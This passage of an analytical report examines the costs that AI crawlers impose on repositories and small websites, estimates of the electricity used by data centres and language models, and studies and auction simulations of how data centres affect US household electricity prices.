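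Amell describes the 90% as repositories that had "problems with aggressive bots", which is a stronger claim than saying they had encountered bots. A more informative figure is the 80% that had suffered repeated interruptions of service, which would be about 53 of the 66. Raskinet, who manages open science at the University of Liège, cites this figure from the survey in the talk *Impact des crawlers IA sur les archives ouvertes*. Whether AI companies sent the bots is again uncertain. Knowledgespeak's *COAR forms task force to address disruptive AI Bots in repositories* describes the crawlers as "often assumed to be AI bots".

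Neither survey can show how common the problem is, because both relied on institutions that chose to answer, and those with bot problems had more reason to do so. Weinberg admits that the GLAM-E results almost certainly have a strong bias of this kind. If the invitation reached 430 institutions and every one with a bot problem replied, the 27 that blamed bots would be 6% of the total, not 63%. The surveys may also overlap, since a university library can run both a digital collection and a repository.

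The figures are more than a year old as well. COAR's main follow-up, according to UKSG's *Mitigating the impact of AI bots* (2026), was a website of advice for repository managers, not a second survey. The reports from PatronView, EN World and Fedora show that some sites still had trouble in 2026, but not whether the proportion has risen or fallen.

### What the stated costs amount to

Few operators publish cost figures. The table includes every case above that has one, or enough detail to calculate one. The SourceHut figure is based on its standard pay of €2,800 a month, which DeVault gives in the proposal for higher prices.

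| Case | What the operator reports | Cost per month | Evidence that AI crawlers caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Docs, one crawler, May 2024 | Bandwidth bill | Over $5,000, later repaid | Crawler identified itself and its company paid |
| Read the Docs, downloads in mid-2024 | About $50 a day if nothing came from a cache | About $1,500 | Cloudflare's classification |
| SourceHut, early 2025 | 20% to 100% of one person's working time | €560 to €2,800 | Behaviour of the visitors |
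| Host for cultural collections, 2025 | Fees up by 10% | $50 for a customer who paid $500 (illustrative) | Host's own judgement |

The first three cases suggest that heavy crawling costs a small organisation from about €560 to a little over $5,000 a month. The highest figure came from a bug that lasted a month. A continuing problem costs from several hundred to perhaps three thousand dollars or euros a month.

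The range is probably too low for the sites in the table. Read the Docs did not price the large amount of staff time it spent. SourceHut's costs include no new hardware, and its pay is below the market rate. If an engineer earns $10,000 a month and spends a fifth of their time on crawlers, that work costs the employer $2,000 a month, not €560. None of the sums includes the time readers and contributors lost while a site was down.

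The range is almost certainly too high for websites in general, because operators whose sites cope with the crawlers have little reason to write about it, and a site with spare capacity on a fixed monthly plan may pay nothing extra. Schubert counted 2.7 million unwanted requests in two weeks and reported irritation but no bill.

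## How much data-centre demand comes from language models

Electricity meters don't record which programs use the power, so researchers have to estimate how much of a data centre's electricity goes to AI. The main estimates don't separate language models from other AI, but language models' share can't be larger than AI's.

### National and world totals

US data centres used about 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The report, from the government-funded Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, excludes cryptocurrency mining. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (EPRI, 2026) gives a similar figure for 2024. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, covers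 the whole world.

| Estimate | Area | 2024 | 2030 | Share of all electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | US | 192 TWh | 649 TWh (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI | US | 177–192 TWh | 380–790 TWh | 9–17% |
| IEA | US | 183 TWh | 426 TWh | About 8% |
| IEA | World | 416 TWh | 945 TWh | About 3% |

The 8% is calculated from the national total that Smith and colleagues use.

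The estimates agree for 2024 but differ widely for 2030. Smith and colleagues' central figure for 2030 is 52% above the IEA's, although both start from sales of computer equipment and use much the same method. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about how many servers and AI chips companies will buy.

EPRI counts building projects instead. Its low case assumes that most data centres now under construction will be running by 2030, along with a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high case includes all of both groups and 30% of the projects in early planning. EPRI's new projections are about 60% higher than its 2024 ones, mainly because companies have announced many more projects.

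### AI's part of the total

EPRI estimates that AI accounts for 15% to 25% of the electricity that US data centres use. Data centres used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, so AI's share was roughly 1% of the national total. Most of the other electricity data centres used ran ordinary services such as websites, company databases and file storage.

AI's share is growing quickly. In Smith and colleagues' central case, AI servers use 55% of all data-centre electricity in 2030. Cooling and power losses add about 14% to the computers' own consumption in buildings that house AI equipment, and including them raises AI's share to about 62%.

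The IEA expects data centres built mainly for AI to use about 465 TWh worldwide in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. They therefore used at most 155 TWh in 2025, less than a third of the 485 TWh that all data centres used. But their consumption rose by 50% that year, so they accounted for up to 52 TWh of the 69 TWh increase in the total.

The US forecasts show the same pattern. If AI used 15% to 25% of data-centre electricity in 2024 and uses 62% in 2030, it accounts for about four fifths of the growth between those years. Estimates of how data centres will affect electricity prices up to 2030 therefore mostly reflect AI, while estimates for the years before 2024 reflect it much less.

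AI's share of data-centre demand also includes servers that recommend products, rank search results and generate pictures and video. None of these sources gives a separate figure for language models.

### From chip sales to terawatt-hours

Smith and colleagues start with market researchers' figures for the servers and AI chips sold each year. They assume that an AI server works for five years, which gives 4.2 million servers with AI chips in US data centres in 2024. Each type of server has a rated power, the most it can draw. Servers rarely draw that much, so the next step is to estimate an average. In the IEA's version of the formula:

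average power = idle power + utilisation × (maximum power − idle power)

Utilisation is a server's average workload over the year, as a share of its maximum. Suppose a server draws 2 kilowatts when idle and at most 10 kilowatts. Smith and colleagues assume that servers training a model run at 80% utilisation, which gives an average of 8.4 kilowatts. For servers that answer users' requests, they assume utilisation reaches 20% by 2030, which gives 3.6 kilowatts. They then add storage and network equipment, and multiply the total by a factor for cooling and power losses.

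The 20% is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from industry experts, who said companies install enough servers for the busiest hours and leave many underused the rest of the time. The previous edition of the report assumed 40%, also on experts' advice. Idle power is uncertain too. It was 20% of rated power in laboratory measurements, but some experts think it could reach 50% where companies keep servers ready to reply quickly.

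If utilisation and idle power were both 30%, the example server would draw 5.1 kilowatts instead of 3.6, an increase of 42% with no new equipment. In Smith and colleagues' model, this change raises the total for all US data centres in 2030 by 21%, more than any other single change they tested.

Chip sales are also uncertain. Companies such as Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips and rarely disclose how many they install, so analysts estimate the numbers from manufacturers' revenue and average prices. Smith and colleagues assume that all these custom chips go to US data centres, although Google runs some of its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Forecasts of the number of AI chips sold in 2030 have recently fallen by as much as half, while revenue forecasts have risen, because companies are buying fewer but more powerful chips.

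Counting building projects, as EPRI does, avoids these problems but requires guessing which projects companies will finish and how hard the computers will run. Watten and colleagues used records of data-centre capacity to study electricity rates. They had no data on actual consumption, so they assumed that data centres use 50% of their capacity.

### Energy per prompt

The other approach starts with a single question to a chatbot. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025. Over at least a day, Google recorded the power drawn by every machine assigned to Gemini, then divided the total by the number of prompts.

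AI chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, and the processors and memory of the computers that hold them for 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for sudden demand accounted for 0.02, and cooling and power losses together for another 0.02, bringing the total to 0.24. Counting only the AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres gives 0.10 watt-hours. Published figures for similar prompts can therefore differ by more than a factor of two just because of what they include.

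Google's breakdown also allows a rough check of the assumed 20% utilisation. Idle machines use about 9% of the electricity that Gemini's computers consume. If an idle machine draws a fifth as much power as a busy one, the machines are busy about two thirds of the time. A busy machine may not be working at full intensity, and Google may fill its machines better than other companies do. Still, this suggests 20% could be too low, in which case the same number of servers would use more electricity than Smith and colleagues calculate.

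Elsworth and colleagues report a median energy use for Gemini text prompts. They rank the models by average energy per prompt and give the average for the model that handled the middle prompt. A small number of long or inefficiently served prompts use far more energy, so the mean is probably higher. Calculating total energy use requires the mean, which Google did not publish. The published median also excludes training and anything other than text prompts.

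OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours, without explaining how the figure was calculated. Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large models running efficiently, with half of queries between 0.16 and 0.60. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates about 0.6 watt-hours for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, warns that the companies' figures are hard to compare because they cover different equipment and kinds of use, but they all fall below one watt-hour.

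Suppose people send one billion text prompts a day and each uses Google's 0.24 watt-hours:

1,000,000,000 prompts × 0.24 watt-hours = 240 megawatt-hours a day

240 megawatt-hours / 24 hours = 10 megawatts on average

A billion prompts a day would use 0.09 TWh over a year, about 0.02% of what the world's data centres consumed in 2025. EPRI estimates that a single large new data centre demands 100 to 1,000 megawatts, or 10 to 100 times the average demand from those prompts.

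In a more generous calculation, the IEA assumes 10 billion queries a day, about the estimated number of internet searches worldwide, at one watt-hour each to allow for some heavier use. The total, about 3.6 TWh a year, is still less than 1% of data centres' consumption and about 2% of what AI-focused data centres may have used in 2025.

### What uses the rest

Training accounts for a large part of the demand from AI servers. Smith and colleagues assume, from market research, that training accounted for about 35% of these servers' power in 2024 and will account for about 20% in 2030. They use these shares to average the utilisation rates for training and serving, which makes sense if the shares are of installed capacity. Training's share of the energy would then be larger, because training servers draw more power on average. If they draw 8.4 kilowatts and serving servers draw 3.6, training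 would use 56% of the energy with 35% of the capacity, and 37% with 20%. On this reading, training may still have used more energy than serving in 2024, although the IEA writes that the balance has already "shifted decisively" from training to serving.

Long answers and agents also use far more energy than short replies. Many newer models produce pages of intermediate reasoning, and an agent may call a model dozens of times per task. The IEA puts a short text answer at 0.05 watt-hours and a task in which an agent calls the same model four to six times, with reasoning switched on, at about 50 watt-hours, or roughly 1,000 times as much. These figures cover only the AI chips and come partly from tests under standard conditions, so a well-run commercial service could use less.

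Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* reports that the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated the electricity used by 1,138 of his own prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, over eight weeks in summer 2026. These prompts used about 600 times as much energy as simple ones, according to OODA Loop's *The real energy use of agentic AI*.

*Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) makes a similar estimate from logs of the text that Claude Code processed. Couch, a heavy user, estimated that a day's use took as much electricity as about 4,400 typical queries, or one run of a dishwasher, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Both results are estimates because neither user had access to the machines, and Couch relied partly on Anthropic's prices as a guide to energy use.

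At 0.3 watt-hours per typical query, Couch's daily use comes to 1.3 kilowatt-hours. Ten million people working like that every day would need an average of 550 megawatts, 55 times as much as the billion simple prompts. Agents run on language models, so this part of the gap comes from language models, even though it barely shows in figures per prompt.

An estimate of language models' electricity use should leave out image and video generation. The IEA estimates that a high-resolution image can take ten times the energy of a short text query, and a video hundreds or thousands of times. A popular video tool could therefore use more electricity than a chatbot that handles many more requests.

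Spare capacity accounts for more. In the example server at 20% utilisation, 1.6 of the 3.6 kilowatts is drawn while the machine is idle. Google's idle machines used a much smaller share, which its figure of 0.24 watt-hours already includes. A company that installs servers ahead of demand, or has fewer users to fill them, would waste more power.

The companies don't publish a breakdown, so we don't know how much each of these uses contributes. In April 2026 the IEA pointed out that none of the companies that publish per-query figures had explained how they would divide their planned capacity between training, video, agents and other work. Willison complained in February that the best disclosure so far, from the French company Mistral in July 2025, also did not separate training from serving.

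### One prompt and one site

A fall in energy per prompt does not necessarily reduce a data centre's electricity demand. If each answer takes half as much energy, the owner can use the same chips to give twice as many answers, or longer ones. The energy Google used for a median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, according to Elsworth and colleagues, yet electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres worldwide rose by half in 2025. As long as companies want more computing than they can buy, a site's demand depends mainly on how many chips it holds and how much power the grid can deliver.

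The IEA studied 21 AI data centres under construction in the US, with planned capacities from 600 megawatts to 5 gigawatts. It estimates that each will use as much electricity as 600,000 to 5 million households. Nineteen are within 65 kilometres of a city with at least 100,000 people, and many will need far more power than the urban area next to them.

Suppose a region's demand peaks at 2,000 megawatts. The servers for a billion text prompts a day would add 10 megawatts on average, or 0.5% of that peak, and a company could spread them over several regions. A 1,000-megawatt campus could raise the region's peak by up to half. It would probably draw less than its full 1,000 megawatts at first, because EPRI finds that new data centres fill up over several years and usually peak well below their stated maximum. But the grid operator has to plan power plants and lines before it knows how much power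 the campus will draw.

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but as much as 20% to 30% in some of the places where they cluster, according to the IEA. In Virginia they already use more than a quarter, and EPRI projects that their share will reach 41% to 59% by 2030. The strain on a local grid depends on how many megawatts a company connects in one place and how soon, regardless of whether the chips there run a chatbot or generate video.

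## Statistical studies of data centres and past electricity prices

Virginia leads the United States in data centres, but its household electricity rates rose by about the national average between 2015 and 2024. California's average price rose by about 40% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs, although it added few data centres for its size. Several studies have used such records to estimate how data centres affected other customers' bills, and they disagree about whether data centres raised or lowered them.

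These studies cover every kind of data centre, and their data mostly end in 2024. EPRI estimates that AI of all kinds used no more than a quarter of US data centres' electricity that year, so the results mainly describe ordinary computing services rather than language models.

### Growing sales and falling prices

In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States*, Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2025) related the inflation-adjusted change in average electricity prices in each of the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024 to eight factors, including growth in electricity sales, rooftop solar, renewable energy targets and natural gas prices. Electricity sales had typically fallen in the states with the largest price increases. Slides from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where Wiser and colleagues work, describe PJM as an exception to this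 pattern. The US Department of Energy funded this line of work, according to slides by Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026), *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States*.

The pattern concerns all electricity sales, not data centres in particular. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because higher prices lead some customers to install solar panels or use less electricity, which reduces sales. Wiser and colleagues reply that demand responds little to price within five years. A common estimate is that a 10% price increase cuts use by about 1% in the short run, so California's 40% increase would cut sales by about 4%. That is small next to the growth in some states but large next to the declines, since no state lost more than about 7% of its sales between 2019 and 2025.

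Comparing places with and without data centres can also mislead, because developers choose where to build and may look for cheap power. Suppose that, without data centres, prices would stay flat in one state and rise by 20% in another. Developers expect this and build in the first state, where their demand raises prices by 5%. Someone who compares the two states sees increases of 5% and 20% and wrongly concludes that data centres keep prices down.

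### The 1947 highway plan

To get around this problem, Watten and colleagues looked for an instrumental variable, meaning something that affected where companies built data centres but had no other connection with electricity prices. They chose the total length of interstate highway that a federal plan gave each state in 1947, long before the 2020 electricity prices could have influenced it. Fibre-optic cables mostly follow the interstates, and data centres need fast connections, so states with more planned highway attracted more data centres.

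Highways also brought people and businesses, which themselves affect electricity prices. Watten and colleagues therefore adjust for each state's population and economic output, and argue that the road plan is then linked to today's prices only through fibre.

The calculation first predicts each state's data-centre capacity from its planned highway length, along with its population, output, household electricity sales, region and the year. It then relates utilities' revenue from households to this predicted capacity, adjusting for the same factors except highway length. This leaves out capacity that the first step doesn't predict, such as data centres that came for cheap power. Because the second step holds household sales fixed, a 1% fall in revenue means a 1% fall in the average price.

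Watten and colleagues had records of 21.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that companies added between 2015 and 2024, excluding cryptocurrency mining. The table gives their results for households, converted to the effect of a 10% increase in that capacity.

| Method | Years | Change in household rates |
|---|---|---|
| Actual capacity, states in the same region | 2015–24 | 0.01% lower |
| Actual capacity, each state over time | 2015–24 | 0.03% lower |
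| Capacity predicted from the highway plan | 2015–24 | 0.35% lower |
| Capacity predicted from the highway plan | 2019–24 | 0.17% lower |
| Highway plan, changes from one year to the next | 2015–24 | No change |

Watten and colleagues prefer the third result, which they round to 0.4% (95% confidence interval 0.14% to 1.2%). They calculate that data-centre growth from 2019 to 2024 lowered the average household's rates by about 6%, or roughly $10 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours at 2025 prices. They describe this growth as 160%, but that is a difference of 1.6 in natural logarithms, which corresponds to roughly a fivefold increase.

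### How well the highway estimate holds up

The highway estimate is more than ten times as favourable to data centres as the simple comparisons. This is unexpected, because if data centres had mainly sought out cheap power, the simple comparisons would be biased in their favour and the corrected estimate should be less favourable. For the highway estimate to be right, data centres must have tended to go where prices would otherwise have been higher. Watten and colleagues suggest this may have happened because developers care most about speed, and utilities that can connect new customers quickly may spend more on their networks.

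Highways may also affect household rates in ways unrelated to data centres. States with long highways may have more factories and warehouses, which also share the fixed costs of the grid. Adjusting for economic output accounts for the size of a state's economy but not for its mix of industries. A state's length of planned highway also never changes, so the method can't compare each state with its own past. It compares states within a region instead, and any lasting difference between them that the adjustments miss will distort the result.

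The highway plan is also a weak predictor of where data centres went. Economists measure an instrument's strength with a number called the F statistic and usually want it to be above 10. Here it is 7.9. The weakness matters because the method in effect divides one relationship by another:

effect of data centres on prices = effect of highways on prices / effect of highways on data-centre capacity

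When the denominator of a ratio is small and uncertain, modest errors in either the numerator or the denominator can change the result a great deal. Watten and colleagues estimate the denominator at 1.30, with a standard error of 0.46. Lowering it by one standard error would raise the estimated saving from 0.35% to 0.54%, and raising it by one would reduce the saving to 0.26%.

Because their instrument is weak, Watten and colleagues use the Anderson-Rubin test, which stays reliable in such cases. In essence, it checks whether planned highway length has any relationship with household rates after the adjustments. The relationship is negative and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The test deals well with the weakness of the instrument, but it would give the same result if highways lowered rates through something other than data centres, such as factories.

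The estimated effect also depends on the period. For 2019 to 2024, it is half as large as for the whole decade, although the highway plan predicts data-centre capacity better, with an F statistic of 21.6. The 6% saving comes from applying the whole-decade estimate to the growth in those later years. Using the 2019 to 2024 estimate instead would give roughly 3%, but the comparison is approximate because the two samples count capacity from different starting years.

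When Watten and colleagues looked only at year-to-year changes, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. They take this to mean that the savings need time to appear. That would fit with how regulators set rates, but the estimate would also be close to zero if data centres had no effect.

State averages can hide costs that cross state lines. PJM's capacity auctions set prices for many states at once, so a data centre in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey. If both states' rates rise together, comparing them shows no effect. Watten and colleagues tested whether data centres affected prices in neighbouring states and found a small increase that was not statistically significant. Their summary for general readers accurately reports that they found no evidence of cross-border effects, but the F statistic for that test was 0.7, far too low to detect an effect or rule one out.

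The data also cover only suppliers that sell both electricity and its delivery. These suppliers account for 93% of household sales. The sample leaves out households in some states that buy electricity from a competing company while the local utility delivers it. Those households may be more exposed to the wholesale market than customers of a utility that owns its power plants.

Watten and colleagues note the risks of scarce equipment and of demand that never arrives. They also note that their method can't detect an effect on the whole country at once, such as a higher price for natural gas. They expect the effect on gas prices to have been small, because generating power for data centres took only about 2% of the gas the US used in 2024. They also warn that the findings may not extend to the largest AI sites, which are so big and built so quickly that they could use up the spare capacity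 that kept rates down.

Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, and the paper lists no outside sponsor. EPRI's main funders are electricity companies, which profit when they have more customers and so have an interest in the result.

### Studies that find increases

Yue and Zeng at the Georgia Institute of Technology compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) reports that retail electricity prices rose by about 5% where a utility served an area small enough to isolate the effect. Beer and colleagues break this down into rises of 6.6% for industrial customers and 3.6% for households, measured over the three years before and after the opening.

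The typical first data centre in this study had a capacity of 10 megawatts. That is a large addition for a small utility but a minor one for a big one, so the result may not apply to the companies that serve most Americans. In counties whose utility also served many other counties, the estimated effects were smaller or not statistically significant. Yue and Zeng say effects there are hard to measure because the utility spreads its costs over all its customers, so the price in one county barely moves. They also can't fully rule out that data centres went to places where prices were about to rise anyway.

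Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found a much smaller increase. When a utility's data-centre capacity doubled, household prices were 0.62% higher, or less than $1 a month, according to *Rising Electricity Rates*, a National Center for Energy Analytics (NCEA) report that Hiatt co-wrote. The increase appeared mainly at cooperatives and utilities owned by towns and cities. There was no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers. NCEA, a research group that worked with the university on the question, blames wind and solar power for much of the rise in rates.

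The same researchers found a clearer effect on wholesale prices. Across 55 pricing zones covering about 30 states, the price rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data centre opened. They suggest that large utilities can protect their customers with long-term contracts, while small ones pass on more of the increase. This would also explain why Yue and Zeng found their effect in small territories. According to Hiatt's summary, the household figures are associations. A fast-growing area may attract data centres and also need expensive new power lines for other reasons, which would make data centres look more costly than they are.

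Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, also used fibre-optic cables in their instrument, but reached the opposite conclusion from Watten and colleagues. They compared US counties between 1995 and 2020 and found that electricity prices rose more in counties with more predicted data-centre growth. They based the predictions on a county's distance to long-distance fibre and its share of college-educated city dwellers in 1980, combined with the growth of the industry abroad.

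The size of that increase is hard to interpret because the units are unclear. Alvarez and colleagues describe their price figures as approximate percentages, which would make the average change across counties, 0.038, a rise of 3.8%. But US electricity prices rose by roughly half over those 25 years, which fits a rise of 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour much better, so the figures are probably in dollars per kilowatt-hour. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. When Alvarez and colleagues compared only counties within the same state, the increase shrank to about a ninth and was no longer statistically significant.

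In a later version of their paper, Alvarez and colleagues use a different instrument, based on where terrain made long cable routes cheap and where cables had access points. In the summary, they again report higher electricity prices, but say that these "emerge later".

In both studies, comparisons within a single state therefore show almost no link between data centres and electricity prices. These comparisons may miss a real effect, because one utility often charges the same rates across many counties. Comparisons between states can detect such an effect, but they also reflect other differences between the states.

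### What "no historical subsidy" means

Beer and colleagues conclude that there is no quantitative evidence that other customers subsidised data centres in the past. Their conclusion rests partly on studies by their own consultancy, Energy and Environmental Economics (E3). Amazon paid for one of these, which compared what its data centres paid with what they cost to serve in the areas of four utilities in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi. Every site covered its costs, and the average surplus was $3.4 million a year. If Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, passed a surplus of that size on to its households, one using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would save about 12 cents on its monthly bill.

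E3 also did a cost-of-service study of Virginia for the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's auditor. Such studies check whether each group of customers pays its share of a utility's costs. In 2024 JLARC reported that data centres were paying the full cost of their service, but that growing demand would probably raise other customers' costs.

Data centres can pay their full share of a utility's costs and still raise household bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year and divides the cost among customer groups according to their share of peak demand. Households account for 60% of the peak and pay $600 million, and businesses pay the remaining $400 million. Data centres then increase peak demand by a quarter, and the new plants and lines cost $500 million a year. Data centres now account for 20% of the peak, so they pay 20% of the new $1.5 billion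 total, or $300 million. Under the utility's rules, this is their full share and they receive no subsidy. But households, now 48% of the peak, pay $720 million, which is $120 million more than before.

If the new equipment had cost only $200 million, the households' bill would have fallen to $576 million. A finding that data centres paid their share in the past is therefore little help in predicting whether the next ones will raise bills. The utility's accounts also don't show how much of the wholesale price is due to data centres. If their demand raises that price, every group's costs go up, though each may still pay its share.

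The effect on household bills also depends on the formula for dividing a utility's costs among its customers. Virginia's utility regulator calculated that new legislation would cut Dominion's benchmark household bill of $170 a month by $5.54 and raise the bills of the largest users, mainly data centres, by 15%, according to Real Radio 804. The utility's total costs would stay the same. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that a fast-growing group of customers can pay too little until the formula is next reviewed.

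The calculation may also leave out some costs. Beer and colleagues discuss a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, of 130 transmission projects for connecting data centres, which utilities in seven PJM states planned in 2024. The projects would cost $4.36 billion, and the plans described only six as free for other customers. Some data centres may have paid part of the cost through contracts that the plans don't show, so $4.36 billion is the most that the group's count can attribute to other customers.

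JLARC's forecast is less favourable than its findings about the past. According to Cardinal News' *Data centers driving immense increase in Virginia energy demand, report says* (2024), Virginia's electricity use could rise by 183% by 2040 if data-centre growth is unlimited, compared with 15% if there is no new data-centre demand. Dominion's household customers would probably pay $14 to $37 more a month by then, according to Axios' *The data center boom could raise your power bill* (2025). That is 8% to 22% of the $170 benchmark bill.

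### Dominion's rates without the growth

*The Load Factor Effect* (Ahern, Alberg and colleagues, 2026), a newer E3 study, estimates what Dominion's households would have paid in 2023 without recent data-centre growth. CloudHQ, a data-centre developer, commissioned the study and reviewed it before publication. Ahern and colleagues first estimated how much of the demand was new. In 2018 PJM had forecast a 2023 peak of 20.3 gigawatts for Dominion's area, and its 2023 forecast for the same year was 21.9 gigawatts. They attributed the whole 1.6-gigawatt difference to data centres.

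They then removed this demand, along with the gas plants, solar farms and transmission lines it would have required, and divided the remaining costs again. Without the demand, households would have paid 13.6 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 13.4, or about $2 more for 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The extra data centres cost the utility $704 million in 2023, and the formula charged them about $763 million.

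The households' saving would have disappeared if the new equipment had cost roughly a tenth more. Ahern and colleagues tested 2,187 combinations of assumptions and found that households saved money in 98% of them, but the tests varied construction costs by only 10% in either direction. Their prices for gas and solar plants come from a 2018 government database. With the 60% increase that Watten and colleagues apply to recent gas plants, households could easily lose money in the same calculation. Ahern and colleagues also leave out any effect on wholesale prices, and they warn that households face higher rates if a utility builds for data centres that never arrive.

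### Whether new power plants follow data centres

Most arguments that data centres lower electricity rates assume that companies build enough new power plants to serve them. Ma (2026), in *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States*, tested this assumption with records from 3,005 counties between 2010 and 2024. The study, which University College London supported, used double machine learning. An algorithm predicted each county's data-centre floor area and new generating capacity from local income, population density, economic output, the county and the year. Ma then checked whether counties with more floor area than predicted also gained more capacity than predicted.

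On average, a 2.7-fold increase in data-centre floor area was associated with 3 megawatts of additional new capacity in the same year, or 2 megawatts after Ma limited the influence of extreme cases. The gain came almost entirely from the western states. Ma found no statistically significant effect in the Midwest or in the South, which includes Virginia and Texas. In the Northeast, data-centre growth was associated with less new capacity.

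Ma also followed counties after their first data centre and found the largest increase in new generating capacity in the third year, which roughly matches the time it takes to build a power plant and connect it to the grid. The estimate for that year is 1,620 megawatts, about 175 times what an average county adds in a year, with a confidence interval from below zero to more than 3,500. A three-year delay is plausible, but these figures are too erratic to establish it.

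A power plant can be in a different county or state from the data centre it serves, so Ma's method misses capacity that companies built elsewhere. The data also leave out plant closures and imported electricity. The result for the Northeast could mean that supply there failed to keep up with demand, or that the region bought the extra power from its neighbours.

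## Simulations of electricity markets with and without data centres

Most of the statistical studies use data that end in 2024, before the sharpest rise in capacity prices reached American households. To estimate how data centres have affected prices since then, or may affect them by 2030, analysts run a market model twice, with and without the data centres' demand, and keep everything else the same. The difference between the two results is the estimated effect.

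These simulations don't need a similar state without data centres for comparison, and they separate the effect of data centres from the effects of wildfires, fuel prices and everything else that changed in the same year. But the results depend on how the analyst represents supply and how much demand they subtract.

### PJM's prices and a household's bill

PJM's capacity auctions set a price per megawatt per day for a delivery year that runs from June to May. The price for 2024/25 was $28.92. It rose to $269.92 for 2025/26, and the next three auctions set prices of $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00, as Oxenham and Youchak report.

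Customers pay for capacity according to their demand in the grid's busiest hours. Suppose a household uses 2.5 kilowatts (0.0025 megawatts) in those hours and its supplier passes on the full auction price:

2024/25: 0.0025 × $28.92 × 365 = $26 a year

2025/26: 0.0025 × $269.92 × 365 = $246 a year

At the latest price, $325.00, the same household would pay $297 a year from June 2028. The increase from $26 to $246 a year is about $18 a month, or 12% of the bill for 900 kilowatt-hours at the national average rate. In New Jersey, where customers are fully exposed to PJM's prices, average bills rose by 17% to 20% in 2025, which Oxenham and Youchak attribute partly to the capacity market.

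The conversion doesn't fit every household. At the Baltimore area's 2025/26 price of $466.35, reported in Inside Climate News' *Consumer Watchdog Accuses Regional Grid Operator of Overcharging Marylanders for Power*, the yearly charge would be $426. PJM (2025) notes that not all customers pay the auction price, because some utilities opt out of the auction and supply their customers from their own capacity, about 11,300 megawatts in 2027/28.

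### The auctions without data centres

Monitoring Analytics, PJM's market monitor, has estimated what each of the last four auctions would have cost if the peak demand forecast had excluded data centres. The first estimate, for 2025/26, was one of many tests in which the monitor changed one feature of the auction at a time, according to the American Public Power Association. The table combines figures from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) with later ones that its president, Joseph Bowring, gave to Utility Dive.

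| Delivery year | Auction held | Total cost | Added by data centres | Cost without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | July 2024 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | July 2025 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $8.9 billion |
| 2027/28 | December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028/29 | July 2026 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | $10.1 billion |
| All four | | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion | $34.2 billion |

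Data centres account for 46% of the total over the four auctions and 38% of the latest one. The amount attributed to them fell from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion even though PJM expected more data centres each time. The main reason is a price cap, which Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated with PJM after the first jump. The last three auctions ended at the cap, so more demand could no longer raise the price.

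Without the cap, the price for 2027/28 would have been $529.80, according to Calpine Energy Solutions' *PJM’s 2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Clears at the FERC-Approved Price Cap* (2025), and the total cost would have been $26.3 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics. If the cost without data centres had still been $9.9 billion, data centres would have added about $16 billion instead of $6.5 billion.

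The last column shows that capacity would have become more expensive even without data centres. According to an excerpt in RTO Insider, the monitor accepts that supply would eventually have tightened without them, but slowly enough for the market to react.

The billion-dollar figures in the table include what data centres pay for capacity, so the cost to everyone else is lower. For the household with 2.5 kilowatts of peak demand, data centres account for at most 38% of the $297 charge for 2028/29, or $113 a year (about $9 a month).

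### Paying for data centres that don't exist yet

PJM buys capacity for a future year and has to estimate how many data centres will be running by then. About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction was for sites not yet built, Utility Dive reported in January 2026. Over the first three auctions in the table, the forecast growth in data centres cost $21.3 billion, or 45% of the total.

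In these figures, existing data centres add almost nothing to the price, partly because of the order in which data centres are subtracted. Suppose a region has 5 gigawatts of existing data centres and expects 5 more. The capacity price is $300 with both groups, $110 with either group alone and $100 with neither. If an analyst removes the planned sites first, the planned sites account for $190 of the increase and the existing ones for $10. If the analyst removes the existing sites first, those amounts are reversed. The combined effect is $200 in either order.

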